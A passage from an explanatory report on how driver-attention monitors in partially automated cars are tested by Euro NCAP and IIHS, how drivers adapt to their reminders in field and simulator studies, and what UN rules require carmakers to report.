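| Sleep | Closes their eyes for up to 7 seconds | After 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

In early trials, one car displayed its estimate of the driver's attention almost in real time, and Grover and Avery noticed that the estimate fell whenever the test driver did routine jobs such as checking the speed. Because this changed the timing of the warning, they had the driver watch the road for four seconds at the start of every test.

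### Owls and lizards

Drivers look away in two main ways. In an "owl" movement, the head turns and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, mostly the eyes move and the face stays forward. A camera that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements, so Euro NCAP scores the two types separately. It also scores a "body lean", in which the driver reaches down to the passenger footwell or turns to look at the rear seat.

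Euro NCAP allows test drivers 0.48 seconds for an owl movement and 0.16 seconds for a lizard movement, or 12 and 4 frames of video. Grover and Avery report that in the early trials, drivers moved their gaze at different speeds, and individual drivers slowed down after repeating the test many times. With time limits, an extra camera and some practice, the measured warning times typically fell within 0.1 seconds of their average, but the glances were rehearsed.

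For each movement, Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the gaze locations that the carmaker claims to cover. A long owl glance has five possible targets unrelated to driving: the two side windows, the passenger's face, the passenger footwell and the central screen. If the laboratory checks three of them, a monitor that fails at one target has a 40% chance of going undetected, and one that fails at two has a 10% chance. A carmaker might get away with one weak spot, but designing a monitor to cover only a few of the targets would be risky.

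Euro NCAP divides phone positions into a basic group, which includes the driver's lap and knees, and an advanced group, which includes a phone held high on the steering wheel, against the instrument cluster or in front of the windscreen. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had probably been using a phone at the top of the wheel. The advanced group is closer to that situation than anything else in these tests, but it may not quite cover it, because Euro NCAP leaves out the central part of the view through the windscreen and its positions high on the wheel are to the left and right of twelve o'clock. Advanced phone detection is also worth only 2.5 of the 25 points, so a car can score well without it.

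### Acting asleep

Testers can simulate sleep by closing their eyes on cue, which is easy to time. Grover and Avery found that some monitors responded readily to this, but suspected that the same monitors might be less sensitive to a driver gradually becoming tired. Other monitors first had to detect a long period of monotonous driving, which made them hard to test consistently on a track. A strict eye-closure test could therefore favour monitors that respond well to simulated sleep, even if they are worse at detecting real drowsiness. To avoid this, Euro NCAP lets carmakers propose another method, subject to its approval.

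For drowsiness, as opposed to sleep, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's dossier and reserves the right to check it. It has no equivalent of the EU's validation, which uses at least ten people who actually become sleepy.

The longest test simulates a driver who has stopped responding. The test driver keeps their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or stares at their lap for at least 14, and continues until the car finishes its emergency manoeuvre. To earn the points, the car must stay in its lane and either stop safely or slow to below 10 km/h.

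### Nuisance alarms

A nuisance alarm is a warning that the driver finds pointless. Unlike a false alarm, it may be technically correct. For example, a driver who looks along a side road for three seconds before a junction has looked away from the road ahead, but will probably find a warning about it pointless.

Grover and Avery treated the timing of warnings as a compromise. Drivers lose confidence in the monitor and eventually switch it off if warnings come too soon. Late warnings catch only the longest glances, and drivers learn little from them about how long is too long. No single limit suits everyone, because people doing a side task at the wheel tend to switch between road and task at a steady rhythm, and the slowest switch a third as fast as the fastest. Grover and Avery settled on a limit of three seconds, or four if the carmaker could justify it.

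Euro NCAP also checks for unwanted warnings on public roads. The test driver notes each irrelevant warning or intervention, including drowsiness alerts given while they feel wide awake. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This check is useful because a monitor that warns far too readily could pass every warning test on the track.

The test procedure doesn't limit the number of unwanted warnings or set a minimum length for the drive. If a monitor gave one unwanted warning every five hours on average, at random times, there would be about a two-in-three chance of hearing none during a two-hour drive. Someone who commutes for an hour a day would hear an average of one per five-day working week.

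Euro NCAP makes it harder for an annoyed driver to silence the monitor. The monitor must be on at the start of every journey, a single quick push of a button must not switch it off, and the driver can't adjust its sensitivity. However, a car that also adjusts its collision systems to the driver's state may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first.

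The adjustment has to make the collision warning or emergency braking start at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 4.4 metres in that time. The car must switch to the earlier setting within one second of the driver looking away. The laboratory compares the timing by driving towards a dummy car or motorcycle, once with the driver watching the road and once with the driver looking elsewhere.

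This is close to what Grover and Avery hoped for, and it spares attentive drivers many warnings. But a driver who hears only one warning per trip learns little about their later glances. Earlier braking also helps only with hazards that the car detects, so it does nothing in a silent failure.

### Grading the car with its assistance on

In the driver monitoring tests, the test driver may use a speed limiter or ordinary cruise control to hold a steady speed, but not adaptive cruise control or lane centring. Euro NCAP also disallows the simpler aids if the carmaker shows that they interfere with the monitor. The 25 points therefore mainly measure how the monitor behaves while a person is driving.

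Partial automation has a grading of its own, which Euro NCAP publishes separately from the stars. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car receives up to 100 points each for vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup. The final score is

score = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

Suppose a car earns 90 points for assistance, 60 for keeping the driver engaged and 75 for backup. Assistance points above the engagement score don't count, so the car's total is 60 + 75 = 135, which makes it "moderate". Better steering would add nothing, but raising engagement to 80 would lift the total to 155 and the grade to "good".

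However, "driver engagement" is a broad heading. Ten of its 100 points depend on the system's name. A name earns all ten only if it includes some form of "assist", and earns none if it includes "auto" or "pilot". Other points are for honest advertising, a clear handbook and a display that shows whether the assistance is on. Another 25 points are for letting the driver steer, for example around a pothole, without fighting the system or switching it off.

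Only the last 25 points concern driver monitoring. Five are for detecting hands on the wheel, and a car that detects them by steering force alone gets none of the five. The other 20 are for responding to long glances away from the road, repeated short ones and phone use while the assistance is on, and the laboratory spot-checks the carmaker's claims.

With the assistance on, the car may wait up to one and a half times as long before warning about a long glance (4.5 seconds instead of three). Euro NCAP requires the delay to depend on the situation, such as whether pedestrians or cyclists are nearby or the car would hit a vehicle ahead within about three seconds. This should reduce nuisance alarms on an empty motorway. But the car can shorten the delay only for hazards it has recognised. If its sensors miss a stopped vehicle, the driver still gets the longer delay when they most need to look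 up.

A car can earn four bonus points from Euro NCAP by locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. This is one of the few rules in these schemes that responds to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single lapse. However, Euro NCAP caps this part of the score at 20 points, which a car can reach without the lockout, so a carmaker whose monitor already earns full marks gains no points by adding the lockout.

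The grading affects the stars in one way. A car that offers partial automation, even as an option, must earn at least half the assisted-driving points for monitoring, and half of those for shared steering, before it can earn any of the 25 driver monitoring points in the main rating. Euro NCAP says that this is "to prevent overreliance". This is a strong incentive to meet the threshold, but the threshold is low. A car needs 12.5 monitoring points, and it could get 15 from hand detection (5), long glances (6) and the lockout (4) without earning any for repeated glances or phone use. None of these points depends on how much drivers rely on the system.

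### The IIHS safeguards test

IIHS runs its attention tests with the automation switched on. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), the test driver travels at the speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a test track, and lets the system drive for at least five seconds. In separate tests, the driver then:

- covers the camera with foil, or their own face with a thin cloth;
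- looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, first with the eyes alone and then with the whole head;
- watches the road while holding a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands;
- does the same with a weight strapped to the steering wheel, to fool its sensor.

The test driver holds a foam block because a driver with full hands can't quickly take the wheel, even in a car that allows hands-free driving. The car must alert the driver within 15 seconds when they look down or hold the block.

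In the main test of escalation, the driver looks down, holds the block and ignores everything the car does. For a good rating in attention reminders, the car must use two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind, such as a tug on the seat belt, or begin to slow down. For a good rating in emergency procedures, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

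Ignoring a single sequence triggers that lockout. IIHS doesn't require a lockout for a driver who obeys every reminder and then looks down again. It also relies on the manufacturer to confirm whether the car has one.

IIHS repeats nearly every test three times and counts the worst result. Before most repeats, the driver gets out, locks the car, gets back in and restarts it. This makes the runs comparable, but it starts a new trip each time, so the test can't show whether a monitor becomes stricter with a driver who keeps looking away. The ten-second limit is also lenient, because a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 200 metres in that time.

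### Fourteen systems in 2024

IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor in its first safeguard ratings (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, March 2024). The best, Lexus's Teammate, gave its first audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for emergency procedures, and no system met all those for driver monitoring.

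An overall grade can be misleading about attention, because IIHS adds up demerits from seven categories. A total of 10 to 29 is acceptable, and anything above 49 is poor. Applying the protocol's demerits to the category ratings that IIHS published gives these totals for the winner and for the hands-free Ford system from the San Antonio crash:

| Category | Lexus Teammate | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|
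| Driver monitoring | 15 | 5 |
| Attention reminders | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency procedures | 5 | 15 |
| Automated lane change | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting after a stop | 1 | 3 |
| Shared steering | 0 | 0 |
| Safety features | 0 | 50 |
| Total demerits | 21 | 73 |

BlueCruise did better than Teammate at monitoring the driver and equally well at reminding them. It was rated poor overall because of 50 demerits in the safety features category, which covers, for example, whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off. Without those demerits it would have been rated acceptable. The same model's monitor failed to warn the San Antonio driver about a series of short glances, a pattern that no IIHS test includes.

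These ratings describe older cars, from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and both Tesla systems ran software from before a recall in December 2023. IIHS expected rapid improvement, partly through software updates, but little evidence shows whether that happened. Its published ratings table lists only these 14 systems, and its news from May to October 2026 announced no new safeguard ratings.

Carmakers may also have had little reason to improve their safeguards quickly, since a car can win the best-known IIHS award whatever its safeguards rating. The criteria in IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention. IIHS is still concerned about driver attention. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, its senior vice president Jessica Jermakian said that IIHS saw no safety benefit from adaptive cruise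 control and lane centring, and that people were more likely to be distracted when using them. IIHS plans to add impairment detection to the criteria for its top award.

### One driver, many short glances

Suppose a driver is on a motorway at 130 km/h with the assistance on. She has one hand on the wheel and a phone in her lap. She repeatedly looks down at the phone for two seconds, then up at the road for one.

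A car that follows Euro NCAP's example rule would warn the driver when her looks down add up to 10 seconds. She reaches that total at the end of the fifth look, 14 seconds after she began and about 500 metres down the road. If the car had the optional lockout, a third such episode within half an hour would switch off the assistance for the rest of that trip.

A car could earn a good rating from IIHS without ever warning a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel and looks away for two seconds at a time. IIHS lets the car wait up to 10 seconds before warning a driver who is looking away, and the wheel sensor detects her hand. If she picks up the phone with both hands, IIHS expects an alert within 15 seconds, even if her eyes are on the road, whereas Euro NCAP gives only five points for detecting hands on the wheel.

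She could also get around Euro NCAP's rule by slowing her rhythm a little. In the version that Grover and Avery describe, the count restarts when the driver looks at the road for more than two seconds. If she looked down for two seconds and up for two and a half, she would never get a warning, although she would be looking at her phone for about 13 seconds in every 30. Euro NCAP accepts other formulas, so some cars may detect this pattern.

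In San Antonio, the rule's 10-second limit might have produced one more warning just before the impact, or none. The driver looked away for four of the last five seconds. If the alert eight seconds before the impact followed five seconds of looking away, as Ford's rule required, he had looked away for at least nine of the last 13 seconds.

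## What happens when drivers use a monitored system day after day?

Test drivers at Euro NCAP and IIHS follow a script, so they have no reason to learn how to avoid a warning. Owners get the same warnings on every commute and can learn what triggers and stops them. Researchers have studied this learning for a month on American roads and for about ten days in a German simulator.

### A month with Autopilot

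In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from IIHS and MIT analysed recordings of 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

Autopilot judged attention only by torque, the turning force that a driver applies to the steering wheel. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot did not use it for monitoring. A hand resting still on the wheel therefore gave the same reading as no hand at all. When the sensor detected no force for a while, the car began a sequence of warnings:

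- The central screen flashed blue and asked for a slight turn of the wheel, without any sound.
- The car sounded one tone, then two, and the light flashed faster.
- The car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The silent stage lasted up to about 15 seconds. Drivers could end the sequence without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

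In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers got 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage, and 16 of those 72 led to a lockout.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
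| Lockouts among all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The rate of silent reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Both changes were statistically significant, although the second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 83%.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points in the seconds around silent reminders. The share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Escalations alone could make it look as if the drivers had become more attentive, because a driver avoids escalation by responding before the first tone. The usual response was a nudge of the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body.

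Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back in the fourth week as in the first, about 2.8 seconds, although the reminders got shorter and Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond faster. The clearer change was that these drivers let go of the wheel again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the warning ended.

The 26% rise also combines two opposite trends. Reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 per 1,000 miles in the first week to about 142, while reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. Some drivers had probably learned to hold the wheel in a way that the sensor could detect, and others had stopped holding it. These figures come from multiplying the rates by the percentages in the table, and they are approximate, partly because nearly a fifth of the silent reminders had no usable video of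 the driver's hands.

It is harder to tell whether the drivers paid less attention to the road. Around silent reminders, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulders was 9 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, but the share spent looking at the central screen was 8 points lower, so the time spent looking at the road was almost unchanged. The researchers coded only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side of them, and about a third of the silent reminders lacked usable gaze data. The study is good evidence that people learned how the reminder worked, but weak evidence about how well they watched the road for the rest of the trip.

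The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and Tesla updated the software several times during the study. A few drivers also accounted for many of the warnings. However, other studies found similar changes. Two of the three groups in the Volvo trials by Reagan and colleagues did more side tasks later in the month, and the Utah commuters in Strayer and colleagues' study got more warnings as the weeks passed. But the commuters were less likely to switch the assistance on in heavy traffic or bad weather, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. Drivers can therefore grow more comfortable with a system without trusting it in all conditions.

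The silent reminder used to check drivers' hands had another drawback, because it drew their eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before the reminder appeared and 56% of the time while it was showing, mostly because they looked at the screen instead.

### How a signal loses its meaning

A driver monitor detects behaviour that usually accompanies attention. This works as long as attentive drivers behave this way much more often than inattentive ones. Once drivers know what the monitor responds to, they can do it without paying attention. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful when people start aiming for it.

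In an invented example, a car tests whether drivers are attentive by checking for a slight turn of the wheel. Four in five of the drivers it checks are attentive. In the first week, 90% of attentive drivers and 30% of inattentive ones turn the wheel in time. By the fourth week, these figures are 95% and 85%, so the check gives much less information about who is attentive.

Chance that a driver who turns the wheel is attentive:

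Week 1: (0.8 × 0.90) / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 92%

Week 4: (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 82%

Even without a check, there is an 80% chance that a driver is attentive. By the fourth week, the check adds almost no information about whether a driver is attentive, even though more drivers pass it than before and just as many are attentive.

IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. They may also learn it quickly. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Atwood, Guo and Blanco in which people developed an internal timer for attention reminders after fairly brief use.

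Adapting to a monitor does little harm when the easiest way to satisfy it is to supervise the car properly. Gaze monitors come closer to this than steering-wheel sensors do. A driver can nudge the wheel with a knee while reading a message, but to satisfy a gaze monitor she has to look up, if only for a fifth of a second. If she looks at the road for two seconds, she has a real chance of seeing a stopped car, even if she looks up only to silence the warning.

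Years of reminders can also leave owners unsure whether they must keep their hands on the wheel. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners who regularly used partial automation. The Tesla owners had had their cars for 21 months on average. Autopilot required hands on the wheel, but 45% thought it let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Some may have meant how long they could take their hands off before the car reminded them, which they had learned from the reminders.

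### Five drives through a simulated city

A monitor that tracks gaze should be harder to satisfy than a torque sensor. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator experiments with such a monitor at the Technical University of Munich. The 45 participants had never used partial automation in a city. Each made five 25-minute drives on the same urban commuting route, a day or two apart.

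The car steered and controlled its speed through junctions, past parked cars and over pedestrian crossings. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the monitor warned them if they looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight, as in the UN rule, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, as in Euro NCAP's example. Before every drive, the researchers reminded participants to monitor the system and the road. The researchers also asked participants to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the trip as comfortable as possible. A tablet with a quiz and videos was within reach.

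In the first experiment, the car drove 22 people without trouble until the end of the last drive. In the second, 23 people met five situations on every drive that the system could not handle, such as certain left turns, a postal van in the lane or heavy rain. Each time, the car gave a sound and a takeover request four seconds before the system switched off.

Both groups experienced a silent failure about 19 minutes into the fifth drive. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not slow down for either. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

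| Response to the silent failure | No announced limits (22 people) | Announced limits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before reaching the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Acted only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues think an attentive driver could have controlled the failure, since the barrier and the crane behind it were easy to see. But 12 of the 45 drivers had a close call or a crash in a car whose monitor applied both the UN and the Euro NCAP time limits.

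### Trust and glances in Munich

The researchers measured trust before and after each drive, using three parts of Körber's questionnaire. In the group without announced limits, trust before the drive was significantly higher on the fourth and fifth days than on the first. Trust tended to rise slightly during a drive and fall back before the next one, and both changes got smaller over time. Measuring trust only once a day would have missed this pattern. After the silent failure, average trust fell in both groups.

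Drivers who met announced limits trusted the system less, averaging 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.54 for the others. Nkusi and colleagues take this as evidence that the limits kept trust in check. But these drivers already trusted the system less before their first drive, and the change in trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers recruited the groups about six months apart, so the gap may come from differences between the participants.

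Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. In the group without limits, individual looks away seemed to get longer until the fourth drive and then shorter in the fifth, perhaps because people expected something unusual in their last session. The shift towards longer looks was smaller in the group with announced limits. Nkusi and colleagues did not test these changes in length for statistical significance, so the changes are only a hint that drivers were adapting to the gaze monitor.

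They suggest that the monitor prevented an increase in the total time drivers spent looking away. That is plausible, but the Euro NCAP rule would have allowed drivers to look away for up to a third of the time, well above their average of 20%. Without an unmonitored group for comparison, it is impossible to know how much of their restraint came from the monitor.

The drivers who encountered the system's limits also looked at the instrument cluster more. Nkusi and colleagues interpret this as better monitoring. However, takeover requests appeared on that display, so some drivers may have been checking for one. That is a reasonable way to supervise a car that signals when it reaches its limits, but it would not reveal a failure that triggers no request.

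### What the simulator can and cannot show

A simulator lets researchers present the same silent failure to every driver, at the same place and after the same experience, without endangering anyone. In the Tesla study, the researchers did not control what the drivers met on the road or measure how they would have handled a failure.

Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, which may make people more willing to look away, but they also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful. In the Munich study, most of the drivers were young men, and the simulator did not move, so they could not feel whether the car was braking. The simulated system also handled city traffic better than current production systems do. Three crashes among 45 people is therefore a poor estimate of the risk on real streets, and even within the simulator, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate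 runs from about 2% to 18%.

Comparisons between groups are usually more reliable than absolute numbers, because the artificial setting affects every group. Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted significantly sooner to the silent failure than those who had not. In random pairs with one driver from each group, the driver who had experienced limits would react sooner about 67% of the time. The difference in close calls, eight against four, could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The researchers also did not assign drivers to the groups at random, so the group that reacted sooner might have been warier from the start.

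The experiments also can't show whether five drives made people worse at handling the silent failure, because nobody met it on the first drive. A newcomer might have reacted just as late. To find out, researchers would have to give some drivers the failure on day one and others on day five.

### Limits that the car announces

If the Munich result holds up, it partly answers Mütze's objection that no regulator could require a system to fail regularly just to keep drivers attentive. Like a failure, an announced limit reminds drivers that they are still needed, but it gives them notice before they have to take over. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that cars warn drivers about possible limits even when the system might have handled them.

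Drivers may come to rely on the announcements. Before their second experiment, Nkusi and colleagues considered that people who had always been warned might wait for the next warning. Their drivers did not react any later to the unannounced failure, which is mildly reassuring, but they had encountered 25 limits in about two hours. Drivers might respond differently if their car announced only one limit a month, and limits are likely to become rarer as systems improve.

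### Escalating alerts and lockouts

Escalating alerts usually get an immediate response. In the Tesla study, 98% of warnings ended before the first tone, but many drivers soon let go of the wheel again. The sequence restarted each time, so a driver who responded promptly could get hundreds of reminders without getting a stricter one.

The choice of signal also matters. In older experiments on Level 2 and Level 3 cars, NHTSA found that the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included nonvisual signals. A first reminder that used sound or vibration might have kept the Tesla drivers from looking at the screen, though it would probably have annoyed them more. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation would leave less time for other activities, but say this needs testing.

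In theory, lockouts deter drivers more strongly than reminders do. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts far more unpleasant. In the month with Autopilot, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. The researchers conclude that lockouts are an effective deterrent, especially for people prone to long periods of disengagement.

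The evidence for this is weak. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and only three others had any. Escalated warnings also became less frequent as lockouts did, and in each of the first three weeks about a quarter of them ended in a lockout. Lockouts therefore became rarer mainly because drivers let fewer warnings escalate. Drivers may have learned to do this from the tones alone, and the study had no comparison group whose cars gave escalated warnings without lockouts.

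Some drivers also seem not to understand what a lockout is. Three of the four who had one tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds later. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first warning began. These drivers then ignored several louder warnings, but the sequence may have started because the sensor missed a resting hand. Drivers are less likely to learn to watch the road from a penalty that seems arbitrary.

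Drivers may accept lockouts more readily if they are told the purpose. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reported on a survey in which a slim majority of owners who had experienced lockouts found them irritating. After hearing what the feature was for, most respondents agreed that it would make them feel safer.

### Prompts that depend on past glances

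Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored one sequence of warnings, but not drivers who kept triggering new ones. A monitor could instead keep a record of the trip and become stricter with a driver who keeps looking away. Nkusi and colleagues propose measuring the share of a driver's glances away from the road that last longer than about one second, and adjusting the warnings accordingly.

Two drivers in a city could each look away for 12 seconds in every minute, at regular intervals, one in 20 looks of 0.6 seconds and the other in six looks of 2 seconds. The Munich monitor would warn neither driver. But at 50 km/h, the second driver covers 28 metres during each look, and a pedestrian could step out unseen in that time. A rule based on the length of past looks would identify the second driver.

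She could adapt to that rule too, but only by looking away more briefly, which would probably make her safer. But a stricter monitor would also give more warnings to drivers who look at a mirror or a junction for good reason, unless it could distinguish those looks from distracted ones.

Nkusi and colleagues did not test their proposal. Mueller and colleagues make a similar proposal, which they call speculative, to take into account how often a driver triggers warnings, how far the warnings escalate and what the driver does afterwards. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*. The tutor reduced inappropriate reliance on the automation in every driving session, but by the last session its users trusted the automation somewhat too little.

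### Steering together

Shared steering keeps the driver physically involved instead of checking on her afterwards. If she steers towards one side of her lane to give a lorry more room, lane centring stays on and keeps assisting. When Mueller and colleagues surveyed owners between August 2023 and March 2024, Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centring the car as soon as the driver steered.

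Each owner watched three videos, filmed from a car of the same make with its automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer driving on the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel while passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely with the swerving one. These are relative differences between small percentages. With the swerving trailer, about 5% of owners with shared steering said they would drive hands-free, compared with about 10% of the others. The two groups did not really differ on the clear road.

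About 43% of owners whose cars had shared steering said they would move to one side of the lane when passing a swerving trailer, compared with 33% of the other owners. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for what people said they would do without the automation.

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), lead author Alexandra Mueller offered one explanation. If a system switches off whenever the driver steers, she said, "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again", so drivers may become reluctant to intervene. But most owners in all four groups believed their system stayed on while they steered, including those whose system did not. It seems unlikely that drivers would be put off by something they hadn't noticed, unless the habit forms without their awareness, as Mueller and colleagues suggest.

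The owners had also chosen their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer certain makes. Shared steering doesn't guarantee that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Two makes offered it, Ford and Nissan, but only Ford's system allowed hands-free driving on some roads. Among owners, 18% of Ford drivers said they always used the system hands-free, compared with 4% of Nissan drivers.

Survey respondents watch a video and say what they would do, already knowing that the trailer is a hazard. Researchers could test shared steering more directly by lending drivers cars that differ only in whether they have it, then staging a silent failure on a test track after several weeks.

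## What must carmakers record and report after approval?

Studies of drivers in partly automated cars have usually followed only a few dozen people at a time, and rarely for more than a month or two. Carmakers have far more owners to learn from, and many of their cars send back data for years. However, the routine reports that authorities require mostly cover crashes and events in which the system stopped working or the driver stopped responding. Neither the original UN rule nor the US crash-reporting order requires carmakers to report how often their cars prompt drivers to watch the road.

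### Serious crashes under the UN rule

Paragraph 7 of UN Regulation No. 171 requires carmakers to monitor their Level 2 systems in service. UNECE calls the most serious events "safety-critical occurrences". These are collisions that injure someone who then needs medical assistance, or that set off an airbag, a single-use restraint or a device that protects pedestrians. The carmaker must notify the approval authority of any such collision if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

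Under the five-second window, a carmaker can't leave out a crash just because the system switched off right before impact. A system also counts as "on" if it is in standby, for example because the driver braked. But if a driver switches the system off completely and crashes eight seconds later, the carmaker doesn't have to report it. Some of these crashes could result from a poor takeover. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts they studied were still unresolved five seconds after the driver took control.

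The first notice is due "as soon as practical" and may contain only basic facts, such as the time, place and type of crash. The carmaker then investigates whether the crash was related to the system. If the system was probably one of the causes, the carmaker must also tell the authority about any design changes it plans. UNECE doesn't specify whether a driver's overreliance makes the system a cause. A carmaker could argue that a crash like the one in San Antonio was the driver's fault, since the driver is always responsible at Level 2.

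When a system needs a remedy, the authority passes the information to all other approval authorities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN has since adopted guidance on sharing incident information through an online database, with all 41 countries present voting in favour.

Carmakers have to report only the crashes they know about, and they may be unaware of many. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a note on its Autopilot investigation, Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

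### The yearly report

At least once a year, the carmaker must also send the authority figures on how the system is performing. The original table contains:

- serious crashes known to the carmaker;
- the number of cars with the system, and the distance they covered with it active and in passive standby;
- driver unavailability responses, the automatic stops that begin when a driver ignores every warning;
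- deactivations that the system started, divided into detected failures, exceeded limits and other causes;
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had determined.

The carmaker reports events both as totals and relative to hours or distance, so an authority can compare years even if the fleet has grown. If the system changes significantly during the year, the carmaker must report the versions separately. This is sensible because a software update can change drivers' behaviour and the monitor's sensitivity at the same time.

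The table says little about attention, though. A driver unavailability response comes only at the end of the warning sequence, up to 18 seconds after a driver has looked away. A driver who looks up at every first warning never adds to that count. UNECE leaves out several kinds of information that would help an authority notice such a driver:

- **Ordinary warnings.** The carmaker doesn't have to count requests to look at the road or hold the wheel, or the more urgent alerts that follow.
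- **Takeover times.** The authority learns how often the system reached a limit, but not how long drivers took to respond.
- **Deactivations by the driver.** These include routine braking for a junction, but also cases in which the driver noticed a failure and stepped in.
- **Glance data.** The report contains neither the share of time that drivers looked away nor the length of their looks.
- **Experience.** The carmaker combines a driver's first day with another driver's third year.

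The authority and the carmaker can agree on additional information, so a determined authority could obtain some of this, but asking for more categories wouldn't guarantee useful answers. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the deactivation reports that companies testing automated cars must file in California. Human test drivers had started 86% of the deactivations on average, sometimes purely out of caution, but only 4% of the reports distinctly described what had happened. Those drivers were supervising experimental cars, so the 86% may not apply to Level 2 owners, but if owners behave at all similarly, UNECE's table leaves out most deactivations.

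### What the 2026 amendment adds

The UN adopted the latest amendments, the 02 series, in June 2026. One item in them, item 4.c of the yearly table, mentions disengagement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late change added the words "while the driver is detected to be disengaged" to that item.

In the original table, item 4.c covers deactivations for "other" reasons, but the new words probably refer to manoeuvres that the car starts while the driver is disengaged. According to GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed reporting on such manoeuvres in December 2025, and an April 2026 draft changes the same paragraph to track manoeuvres that the car starts. If so, the carmaker would have to report, for example, how often a car changed lanes by itself while its monitor classified the driver as inattentive.

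That figure would be useful because it would show whether the car acts when it has evidence that nobody is supervising. But it depends on how the monitor classifies the driver. It would miss a driver who holds a phone in front of the windscreen if the camera classifies them as watching the road. The change also doesn't cover the far more common case of a driver who looks away while the car simply stays in its lane.

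The amendments also end the acceptance of certain type approvals, presumably those issued under earlier versions, on 1 September 2029. Some carmakers may therefore keep filing the older table for several years.

### How a report can show improvement while reminders rise

Suppose that in each of two years, a carmaker's fleet drives one million kilometres with the system on. The monitor issues a reminder when a driver seems inattentive, and a louder warning if the driver doesn't respond.

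| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
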